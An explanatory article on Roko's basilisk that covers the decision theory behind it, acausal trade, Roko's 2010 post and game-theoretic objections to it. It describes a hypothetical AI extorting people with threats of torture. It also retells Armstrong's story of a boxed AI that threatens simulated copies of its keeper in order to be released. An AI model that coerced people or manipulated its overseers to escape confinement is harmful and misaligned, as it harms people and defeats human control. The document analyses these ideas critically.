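# Roko's basilisk: threats from hypothetical future AI and the effect of fear on reasoning

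## Predictors, copies and theories of rational choice

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligent AI would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted it in 2010 to the discussion site LessWrong, where most commenters rejected it. Most of its concepts come from decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it does not know what will happen. Philosophers had been debating those concepts for forty years before Roko's post, mostly through puzzles about money in boxes.

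Three other terms come from speculation about AI. A superintelligence is an AI whose abilities far exceed those of humans in almost every field. A singleton is a decision-maker so powerful that no rival can oppose it, and in discussions of the basilisk the word means a superintelligent AI with that power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the basilisk, CEV was meant to give a machine human goals while leaving room for moral progress. No singleton exists, and nobody knows how to turn CEV into a program.

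### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student wondering whether to study for an exam. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that passing is worth 10 to him and the effort of studying subtracts 1. He has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, and not studying has one of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so he should study.

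The encyclopedia's student nearly decides not to study because he overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. He reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well rest. Decision theorists call an argument of the form "this act is better whatever happens" a dominance argument. Such an argument is reliable only when the choice has no bearing on what happens. Much of the dispute below is about whether "no bearing" means that the choice has no physical effect on the outcome or that the two have no connection of any kind.

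### Two boxes, and a copy in the next room

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that divided decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take only that box. The contents can no longer change. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% correct predictions.

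In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In one version, the players are exact copies of each other, in separate rooms, who weigh the same considerations in the same way. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same problem as Newcomb's, and with the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares choose, the two problems have the same payoff table.

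| The agent's choice | Predictor expected one box, or copy cooperates | Predictor expected two boxes, or copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best physical effects. Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so nothing the agent does now can change the probability *p* that it is there. Taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*.

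The steps are the same against the copy, with *p* now standing for the probability that the copy cooperates. No signal passes between the rooms, and defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000 when each could have had $1 million if both had cooperated. A follower of CDT usually does no better with the boxes, because a good predictor predicts this reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty.

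An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news to learn they had performed, and so treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 99%, so one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the million is there with probability 1%, so both are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. With these sums, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. In the other puzzle, an agent who learns that they have cooperated also learns that their copy has, so the follower of EDT cooperates and collects the million.

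EDT seems to do better in that case, but it does worse when the evidence misleads. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a gene whose carriers tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. Chewing protects people whether or not they have the gene: 89% of carriers who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. A follower of EDT who does not know whether she has the gene would treat chewing as evidence that she does, so she abstains and loses the protection. A follower of CDT chews, because chewing cannot give anyone the gene. Some defenders of EDT answer that the EDT follower can already feel the craving, so chewing provides no new evidence about her genes. But the same defence, applied to Newcomb's problem, leads its proponents to take both boxes.

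### Binding oneself in advance

An agent who wants both the million and the protective gum needs a principled difference between a predictor and a gene. Yudkowsky finds one in precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that may be unattractive when the time comes. If, before the predictor has done her work, a follower of CDT can irrevocably resolve to take one box, he does so at once, because the resolution will physically cause her to fill the box. He would turn down an equally binding resolution never to chew gum, because no resolution will alter his genes. So the two cases differ even under CDT, provided the chance to precommit comes before the prediction.

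In a story by Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT would not pay, because paying would gain it nothing more. A follower of EDT would also keep the money, because by then paying would only be evidence of being $1,000 poorer. Neither can sincerely promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both in the desert. Either would have lived if it could have bound itself in advance to pay.

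### One decision in many places

Logical decision theories get the same result without the binding. An agent following one chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too. On this view, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent is like a second calculator doing the same sum.

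The agent therefore asks what would follow if her decision procedure output "one box", rather than what would follow if only the movement of her hand changed. The predictor's model of the procedure would very probably have given the same output, and the box would be full, so taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. The copy runs the same procedure, so it cooperates when she does. The gene neither runs nor models a procedure, so it stays the same in both of the cases she imagines, and she chews the gum. In Parfit's desert she pays, because an agent whose procedure outputs "keep the money" never reaches the city.

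Yudkowsky proposed the first theory of this family, timeless decision theory (TDT). It extends CDT by including the result of the agent's own reasoning in her picture of the world, as a fact on which several physical events depend at once. TDT was discussed well before it was published. The cryptographer Wei Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would write it up soon, and so posted an alternative on LessWrong. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes a program that looks for every place in the world where it is called with a given input, and picks the output that leads to the best overall outcome. This became updateless decision theory (UDT), which Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits jointly to Dai and Vladimir Nesov.

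UDT differs from TDT in being "updateless", as one of Dai's examples shows. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she asks the agent for $100. On tails she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent who reasons from that result can only lose by paying, but before the toss, a policy of paying would have gained $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* explains that both theories recommend the act one would have precommitted to, but TDT takes the agent's observations as given and UDT sets them aside, which is why a follower of UDT pays in this case and a follower of TDT does not.

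Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky published with his colleague Nate Soares, is the successor to both. It is stated more tidily but mostly recommends the same choices. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, suggest thinking of FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a rule for acting instead of a single act, and it counts what follows logically from the rule as an effect, as well as what follows physically. They also explain why AI researchers care about puzzles that people almost never face. People do not have exact copies, whereas anyone with access to an AI system's code can duplicate or inspect it.

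### A live disagreement

Philosophers still disagree about which of these theories is right. The best-known argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, as if a superintelligence gave money to anyone who believed the sky was green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can even accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor arrives, while holding that the act itself is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they reason, and that anyone can take one box. The two sides disagree about what a theory of rationality should assess. Causal decision theory has the stronger case if the question is which act does the most good given what is already in the boxes, but not if the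 question is which way of deciding leaves people best off.

Someone who follows one of the logical theories has to work out what would be true if a fixed computation had a different result, which is like asking what would be true if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they say that discovering which events depend on a decision in this way is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he says he thinks the account is wrong.

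Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked English-speaking philosophers a hundred questions. Of the 1,071 who answered the one on Newcomb's problem, 31% favoured one box, 39% favoured two, and 31% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown posted on LessWrong. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus, and suspects this is partly because authors declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to do well.

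Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. But he argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness the simulated person would also be conscious and unable to tell whether she was the simulation or the original. If she is the simulation, her choice physically causes the box to be filled or left empty. Neal argues that CDT itself then recommends taking one box.

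### Trade without contact

The remaining idea is acausal trade. "Acausal" describes influence between agents who cannot affect each other physically but can reason about each other's decisions. In acausal trade, two such agents both gain because each predicts what the other wants and does it. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* gives the example of one agent that values time and another that values space, each of which may find itself where the other's resource is plentiful. In a simpler example, two gardeners live on separate islands and have no way to contact each other. One wants the world to contain as many orchids as possible, but her island suits ferns. The other wants as many ferns as possible, but his island suits orchids. Each can grow either one bed of the plant they want or ten beds of the plant the other wants. If both grow what the other wants, the world has ten beds of each plant instead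 of one.

The temptation to cheat is the same as in the table above. The orchid-lover would do best if she grew her single bed of orchids while the other gardener grew ten more for her. But if he can predict her well enough, he foresees this and grows ferns for himself, which leaves her with one bed. The trade works only between agents who can predict each other and would act differently if they foresaw a cheat, and only if each has something worthwhile to offer. Neither gardener can be sure that the other exists. On these numbers, the orchid-lover should grow ferns only if she puts the chance of a willing and able partner above one in ten, because a one-in-ten chance of ten beds is worth the same as the single bed she gives up.

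LessWrong's entry defends caring about orchids one will never see by pointing out that people already care about strangers in distant countries, and even wish that the long dead had not suffered. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls the idea speculative, which is fair, because the gardeners' bargain depends on predicting strangers better than human beings can. The two agents do not need to be alive at the same time, so one may live in the other's future.

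## What Roko argued in 2010

Roko set out the argument on 23 July 2010 in a LessWrong post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The threat from a future AI was only part of the post. Yudkowsky soon deleted it, but copies survive. RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, gives a detailed account in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

Part of the idea predated Roko's post. According to RationalWiki, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had written in March 2010 about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of timeless decision theory. The name came from a comparison made by a commenter, who said Roko's post reminded him of a David Langford story about an image that harms anyone who looks at it. Langford had named the image after the basilisk, a legendary serpent with a deadly gaze.

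### The burden and the trick

The burden in the title falls on people who believe their money could help prevent human extinction. Roko had described it a day earlier in a post about donors to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the research charity behind LessWrong. According to RationalWiki, the Institute used to claim that every dollar it received saved eight lives. By that figure, $1,000 spent on a holiday would have saved 8,000 lives if donated, so a donor who believes the figure will find almost any spending on family hard to justify. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave because the donors were giving away too much of the couple's money.

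The billionaire trick was meant to let such people be generous at little cost. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Physicists disagree about whether this is true. If it is, someone who gambles on a quantum event wins in some branch, even if winning is very unlikely. Roko therefore suggested buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate any winnings to AI research. The donor would lose the price of a ticket in nearly every branch and give away a fortune in a very few. When a commenter asked whether he was doing all this himself, Roko answered "sure".

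On average, the trick gives the charity less than a direct donation would. Suppose a $2 ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning $100 million. Averaged over the branches, the charity gets $1 per ticket, half of what it would get if the donor gave it the $2 directly. So the trick helps only if what matters is that some version of the donor gives a huge amount. Roko thought that a future AI might see it that way when deciding whom to punish.

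### The argument in six premises

In the central passage, Roko described what might follow a "positive singularity", in which a superintelligence arrives and things go well. Roko saw an "ominous possibility" that the superintelligence would have precommitted to punish people who knew about existential risks (risks of human extinction or permanent collapse) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. The future might then be one of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored the problem, and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. Roko called this unjust, but thought a utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total good they do, would commit this kind of injustice.

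Roko did not number his premises. Set out one at a time, they are:

1. People will probably build a superintelligent AI that follows CEV and has no rivals. (Later: how likely this particular AI is, and what other AIs might want instead.)
2. The AI will reason acausally, choosing as if its decision also settled what people in its past predicted about it. (Later: whether the AI would have a reason to punish.)
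3. The sooner the AI exists, the more lives it saves. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them. (Later: whether an AI with humane goals would use torture to that end.)
4. The prospect of punishment will make people give more. (Later: whether it is rational to give in to such a threat.)
5. The AI can punish the people concerned, or copies of them if they have died. (Below: why a copy's suffering would matter to the original.)
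6. The AI can influence only people who have thought about it, so those are the people it will punish. (Later: whether anyone can know enough about such an AI for its threat to reach them.)

If all six premises are true, the AI has a motive to punish anyone who understood the argument but held money back. The argument owes its reputation to the last premise, which implies that people who have never heard of the AI are safe, so reading about it seems to put them at risk. Roko even suggested that if fear led people to give more, the AI would have a stronger motive to punish. But the argument needs all of the premises, and there are strong objections to nearly every one.

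### Alice and Bob

In Roko's argument, an AI that does not exist yet can put pressure on people living now. Later accounts explain this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice, who is alive today, has a complete copy of the code for Bob, a computer program that nobody has run yet. She is certain that someone will run it one day. Bob is programmed to check whether Alice left him a large sum of money. He will do things she likes if she did, and things she dislikes if she didn't.

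Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice would lose 10 by leaving the money and 100 from the things she dislikes. She reads the code, predicts what will happen if she doesn't leave the money, and leaves it. Bob has not sent her a message or physically affected her. His threat works only because she predicts it, and a threat meant to work this way is called acausal extortion.

In this version Bob follows instructions. Suppose instead that he chooses for himself, and that punishing Alice would cost him 1. By the time he chooses, Alice has either left the money or kept it, and punishing her can't change that. If he follows CDT, he therefore won't punish her. Alice can work this out from his code, so she keeps her money.

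Under a logical decision theory, Bob instead treats Alice's model of him like the second calculator in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, which shows whatever his own procedure outputs. If his procedure outputs "punish Alice if she didn't pay", her model shows that and she pays, but if it outputs "never punish", she keeps the money. Bob does better by being the kind of agent who punishes, and because Alice pays, he never has to spend the 1. So the reasoning that lets two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma also seems to let a later agent blackmail an earlier one.

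The example's assumptions favor Bob. Nobody has the code of a future superintelligence or can be certain that a particular one will exist. If Alice put the chance of Bob's existence at 5%, she would lose only 5 on average from his threat and would do better to keep the money. The example also assumes that Alice pays whenever she would lose less by paying than by being punished. If she were committed to refusing, Bob would lose 1 and gain nothing from a policy of punishing her.

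### What Roko concluded, and what people heard

Roko thought he had found a reason not to build an AI that follows CEV. He did not conclude that everyone should help to build it. One commenter objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the Singularity Institute's gates, rather than more donations. Roko agreed, and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". RationalWiki also quotes his proposal to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (people working to reduce existential risk).

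In the version most people have heard, the advice is the opposite. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a dilemma in which people either help create the AI and become obsolete, or don't help and perhaps suffer eternal punishment. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, as it stood in March 2026, correctly describes the AI as otherwise benevolent. But it also likens Roko's argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God, and says Roko's argument proposes that a rational person should contribute to the AI's creation. This is basilisk-style reasoning, which means choosing what to do now out of fear that a hypothetical future agent will punish the other choice.

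| | Roko's post | The popular version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Follows CEV and is meant to be good for humanity | All-powerful, and often simply vengeful |
| People at risk | Potential donors who knew about existential risks | Anyone who has heard of the AI |
| The AI's demand | All of a donor's disposable income | Help in creating the AI |
| The advice | Design a different kind of AI | Help to build this one |

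Rob Bensinger tried to correct the popular version on LessWrong in October 2015, when the site lifted its ban on the subject. He attributed the mistake to confusing "P implies Q" with "P, therefore Q". Here P is "people build an AI that follows CEV and reasons acausally", and Q is "the AI tortures donors who held back". Roko asserted that P implies Q, which does not commit him to P. Similarly, an engineer who says that a dam at a certain spot would flood the village is probably arguing against the dam. The popular version is like a report that the village will flood and that the villagers had better help build the dam.

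The popular version assumes P, infers Q, and then advises people to help, whereas Roko found Q intolerable and so wanted to prevent P. Bensinger also noticed that writers who called the argument a fundraising tactic never gave an example of anyone using it that way. He thought this mattered because accusing people of trying to extort money with a bad argument is much more serious than accusing them of running a website where someone once posted one.

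Bensinger is right about Roko's main conclusion, but the post does provide some basis for the popular version. Roko mentioned giving more to escape punishment, though he added that this might make matters worse, and he offered the lottery ticket as a cheap way to comply. Only someone who thinks P is fairly likely would need either option. It is also understandable that readers take P for granted, because "Don't build it" is advice for a whole society, and someone who accepts it may still worry about what happens to her if other people build it anyway.

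### Would the copy be the same person?

Roko's central passage describes current donors living in a terrible future. An AI that arrived within their lifetimes could punish them directly, so the passage does not depend on copies. The argument includes copies because many donors might die before the AI arrives. As RationalWiki describes the post, the AI might simulate people to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations for it to influence the originals.

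To copy someone who had died, the AI would have to reconstruct their mind from whatever records were left. RationalWiki objects that most of the necessary information would no longer exist, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered. A reconstruction from old emails and photographs might resemble the original person only superficially.

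But even if the AI could make a perfect copy of a woman who will be dead by then, it isn't obvious why she should fear for the copy any more than for a stranger. One answer, which RationalWiki attributes to Yudkowsky, is that the copy would be her. On this view, a person is a pattern of information, and any computer that runs the pattern is running that person, because nothing distinguishes one instance as the original.

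A reader defended a similar view in the comments on Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on simulation and acausal trade. He argued that people care about whoever will wake up in their bed tomorrow because that person will have their memories. A simulation would have those memories too, so he thought caring about the simulation was about as reasonable.

Another commenter replied that he cares about his future self because he will become that person, whereas a copy's experiences will never be his. People who think this way hold that identity depends on an unbroken stream of experience, so they have to explain what happens in dreamless sleep or under general anaesthetic, when the stream seems to stop. One of them answered that sleepers go on having experiences but forget them. That is possible for sleep, but harder to believe for general anaesthesia.

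Slate Star Codex also published a more extreme form of the idea on April Fools' Day, at least half in jest. If there cannot be two copies of one consciousness, then duplicating a person only gives the same consciousness a second place to run. An AI could run a million identical copies of someone and then change what they experience, and 99.9999% of the person would be inside the simulation. A reader objected that, by this logic, building an exact replica of someone on the Moon would make the person on Earth half as conscious. He suspected that there is no answer to which copy is "really" the same person, because the idea of a self developed in a world without duplicates. He thought people might reasonably care about copies to the degree that the copies resemble them.

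RationalWiki says the basilisk is meaningless to anyone who thinks a copy of her would not be her, since she wouldn't feel the copy's pain and the AI would gain nothing by hurting it. This goes too far, because the AI might arrive while she is alive, and because some people would make sacrifices to spare a stranger from torture. RationalWiki's stronger point is that anyone who identifies with her copies gives whoever can make them great power over her. Someone who doesn't identify with her copies has no selfish reason to fear what happens to them after she dies, unless she might already be one of them.

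### Armstrong's boxed AI

That possibility comes from a story that Armstrong posted to LessWrong in February 2010, "The AI in a box boxes you". A superintelligent AI is confined to a computer, where it can only think and exchange messages with its keeper, Dave. The AI tells Dave that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for what will feel like a thousand years. Dave doesn't care about copies. The AI then says that it will start each copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to let it out. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

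In the Slate Star Codex version, the AI has already made a million copies of Dave. If it is telling the truth, a million and one Daves are reading the same message, and only one is outside the simulation. None can tell which he is, so each should put his chance of being the original at one in 1,000,001. This gives even a selfish Dave a reason to obey, and since they all reason alike, the real Dave opens the box too.

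The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended the step about probabilities with a thought experiment. In it, Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

Dave has no evidence for the AI's claims beyond its word. Some LessWrong readers doubted that a machine could learn enough about a man through a text screen to copy his mind. Others pointed out that only the real Dave can open the box, and the AI can't torture him. The threat works only because the real Dave, who could safely refuse, doesn't know he is the real one.

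Yudkowsky said that he would press the reset button, and that any AI able to simulate him would know this and have no reason to threaten him. Dai replied that the AI could claim that it had already tortured or spared the copies, depending on what its simulations showed Dave would do, so resetting the machine would come too late to help them.

According to RationalWiki, Roko did not use Armstrong's argument, although people sometimes conflate the two arguments. Armstrong's is weaker when applied to the basilisk because, unlike Dave, someone worrying about the basilisk has received no message saying that the copies exist. She has to imagine both the AI and the number of copies, so she has no basis for odds of a million to one.

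Also, if she is a simulation, the AI that runs her already exists, and her donations cannot bring it about sooner. A follower of a logical decision theory could answer that she and the original run the same decision procedure, so her choice still determines what the original gave. Then the chance of being a simulation might explain her fear, but the AI's motive for threatening her would have to come from the same kind of link as the one between Alice and Bob.

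## Whether the AI would have a reason to punish

Discussions of Roko's basilisk often conflate three motives an AI might have for punishing people. It might punish for deterrence, so that its threat will work on the people it wants to influence. It might punish for retribution, because it believes the people it punishes deserve to suffer. Or it might punish out of cruelty, because it wants them to suffer regardless of what they have done.

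Roko's argument depends on deterrence, because his AI punishes people only to make them give more. If they would have given as much without the threat, the AI would have no reason to punish anyone.

Suppose instead that an AI valued retribution. It would want to punish even if punishment achieved nothing further, as some people want a murderer locked up even if this deters nobody. But there would then be no reason to expect that helping would protect anyone. The AI would punish whatever it regarded as an offence, and nothing in Roko's argument implies that the offence would be a failure to donate. It might blame the people who rushed to build powerful AI, or those who helped only because they were afraid.

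Helping a cruel AI would be no safer than refusing, since it would hurt its helpers too. Someone frightened of the basilisk may imagine that the AI hates her and also that obeying it would protect her. But she has no reason to expect an AI that hates her to spare her for obeying, and an AI interested only in deterrence would not hate her.

### Punishing after the fact

The main objection to Roko's argument is that the AI would have no reason to follow through on the threat. By the time it could punish anyone, potential donors would already have given or held back. If it was built in 2070, hurting people who could have got it built in 2060 wouldn't change the date. Punishment would use at least some computing power, and the AI would gain nothing from it.

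Economists and strategists call this the problem of credible threats. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to burn down his own shop, with himself and a robber inside, if the robber touches the till. The robber won't believe him unless the shopkeeper is plainly mad or has wired the till to a bomb. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such cases during the Cold War. The philosopher Gregory Kavka writes in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that Schelling and others noticed that being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information can help someone deter others.

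Reinhard Selten, a German economist, turned the point into a formal test in 1965. A set of plans is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own plan. Selten's test also requires each plan to be the best one from every position the game could reach, including positions the plans are supposed to prevent. Plans that pass are called subgame perfect.

To see how Selten's test works, suppose the money in the earlier example of Alice and Bob is worth 50 to Bob. In one Nash equilibrium, Alice pays and Bob would punish her if she didn't. She would lose 100 by refusing and only 10 by paying, and Bob gains nothing by changing a plan he never has to carry out. In another, Alice keeps her money and Bob never punishes. Once Alice has refused, Bob would lose 1 by punishing her and nothing by leaving her alone. He would therefore leave her alone, so the equilibrium with the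 threat fails Selten's test, while the one without it passes.

Many real threats are credible because carrying them out makes later threats more effective. A gang that burns down one shop for refusing to pay can more easily collect from the others on the street. But people only have to create Roko's AI once, and after that it has no one left to persuade to build it. It might want people to obey its later orders, but it could punish those who disobeyed them, and would gain little by punishing people for what they did with their money decades earlier.

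This objection is decisive if causal decision theory (CDT) is right. Yudkowsky, whose own theory Roko was using, thinks it isn't enough. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for frightened readers, reproduces his 2014 statement in full. In it, he calls the lack of any incentive to follow through the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk, but adds that most challenges to the claim that rational agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma also apply to this objection. Selten's test is whether an action is best from here on. Logical decision theories instead recommend following the decision procedure that does best overall, which is why their followers cooperate with a copy. Anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because that procedure does best overall needs some further argument against the basilisk.

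### The argument over nuclear threats

Philosophers had a similar dispute about nuclear weapons. In Kavka's central example, a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, slow the world's recovery and perhaps wipe out the human race. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend to do something even when actually doing it would be wrong.

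Intending to do wrong is normally wrong in itself. Someone who plans a murder is hardly better than a murderer if he fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka explains that most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. If it succeeds, the threatened act never takes place.

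David Gauthier went further in 1984. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, explains that Gauthier started from cases in which an agent does best by intending an act but not by performing it. Gauthier held that because the intention is rational in such cases, the act is rational too. So if a country was rational to adopt its threat, it would also be rational to carry it out, even if it had nothing left to defend. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly argued that a legitimate threat needs no separate justification when it is carried out.

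Gauthier's reasoning depended on the unity of the agent over time. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) reconstructs it as the claim that it would be strange for an agent who had not changed to become irrational simply by doing what she had rationally resolved to do. Kroon replies that this argument is insufficient, because an agent who rejects vicious and useless acts in every other case is hardly being true to herself when she resolves to commit one.

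David Lewis, who had argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, also disagreed with Gauthier. "To form an intention today is one thing", he wrote in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), and to retaliate tomorrow is another. He saw no inconsistency in approving of the first and condemning the second. He considered, on Gauthier's behalf, the reply that implanting a real intention in yourself requires implanting a desire to carry it out, so carrying it out would satisfy a desire you really had. Lewis answered that it would satisfy that desire but defeat most of your others.

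This disagreement resembles the dispute about Newcomb's problem. Kavka and Lewis side with the causal decision theorists who think it is rational to become a one-boxer before the predictor arrives but a mistake to leave the $1,000 behind later. In 1984, Gauthier was closer to the logical decision theories, because he judged an act by the plan it belonged to.

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats. He compares threats with promises. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better with the other's help. The farmer whose crops ripen first promises to help the other in return. Keeping his word then takes some work, but he is still better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. But carrying out a failed threat leaves the person who made it worse off than if he had never made it.

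In Parfit's desert case, a traveller who keeps the promise to pay $1,000 on reaching the city is poorer than one who breaks it, but much better off than one whom the driver left behind. By contrast, if Bob punishes Alice after she has refused, his payoff is 1 lower than if he had never been a program that makes threats. So someone who thinks a rational agent keeps promises even when breaking them would leave it better off can consistently deny that such an agent carries out failed threats.

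Gauthier did allow that threats might be rational as part of a general policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices may be better off overall, even if some of the retaliation costs more than it recovers. This is probably the most useful part of the nuclear debate for a defender of Roko's argument. The AI would be threatening many people under one policy, and the donations from those who gave in might be worth far more than the resources spent punishing the rest. Gauthier ruled out only what he called apocalyptic threats, in which the threatener would lose more by carrying out the threat than the whole policy could ever gain. Punishing the people who did not give in would not be a loss on that scale for a superintelligence. Gauthier also suggested that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be to resist, in which case threats might never benefit the threatener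 among fully rational people.

Kavka's country forms its intention before its enemy decides whether to attack, but Roko's AI can't intend anything until it exists, and by then the donors have already decided. An intention formed that late deters no one, so Kavka's reason for calling it right doesn't apply. Gauthier's 1984 argument doesn't apply either, because the AI never adopted a threat that it could now carry out. Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted", but it could not have bound itself before it existed.

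The AI's programmers could build it to punish. Kavka mentions that strategists consider handing retaliation over to a machine, or to people known to be vengeful, when no one would believe that the threatening party would retaliate. But an AI built to punish non-donors would be carrying out its programmers' threat. The programmers would have to tell people about the threat for it to work, and other people could try to stop them.

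Without such programmers to make the threat, Roko's argument needs one of the logical decision theories. The AI must treat its decision to punish as determining what people predicted about it decades earlier. Whether punishing is worthwhile then depends on how closely those predictions follow what the AI does.

### Why it would do better to bluff

An AI that wants people to fear punishment has two options when it finally exists. It can punish those who didn't help, or it can leave them alone and keep whatever it gained from their fear. Let V be the value it places on having been created, and C the average cost of punishing people. Really punishing them is worthwhile only if

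V × [P(created | it punishes) − P(created | it only seems to)] > C

P(created | it punishes) is the probability that people create the AI if it is the kind that really punishes, and the other term is the probability if it is the kind that bluffs. The AI has to calculate both probabilities as a follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) would, ignoring the fact that it already exists. Otherwise both are 1, the difference in brackets is zero, and punishment is a pure loss.

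The bracket is also zero if people can't tell an AI that would punish them from one that is bluffing. They will then fear both equally and work equally hard to create either, so the bluffing AI gets the same benefit without using resources to punish anyone.

As an invented example, suppose V is 1,000,000 and C is 100, and people have a 50% chance of creating the AI if they don't believe it will punish them and a 51% chance if they do. If they judge its policy correctly 60% of the time, they believe a real punisher's threat 60% of the time and a bluffer's threat 40% of the time. The real punisher then has a 50.6% chance of being created, and the bluffer has a 50.4% chance. The table gives the value of each policy to the AI, after subtracting what the AI loses by punishing.

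| How often people judge the policy correctly | Really punishing | Only seeming to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (they are guessing) | 504,900 | 505,000 |
| 50.5% | 504,950 | 504,950 |
| 60% | 505,900 | 504,000 |
| 100% | 509,900 | 500,000 |

When people can only guess whether the AI will punish, bluffing is better by exactly the value of the resources that punishing would use. But this changes if they do slightly better than guessing. The two policies are equally good when people are right 50.5% of the time, and if V were a thousand times larger, they would be equally good at 50.0005%. The resources might be trivial compared with what is at stake, so it is not a good reply to the basilisk that a superintelligence would have better things to do with its computers. The case against follow-through depends on people's beliefs having no useful connection with what the AI will do.

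As far as anyone can tell, the AI would have no reason to punish. People fear the basilisk because of a 2010 post and the articles and videos that followed it, all of which would be the same whether or not a future AI punished anyone. The AI could bluff by doing nothing, and it wouldn't have to deceive anyone, because the rumour began long before it existed.

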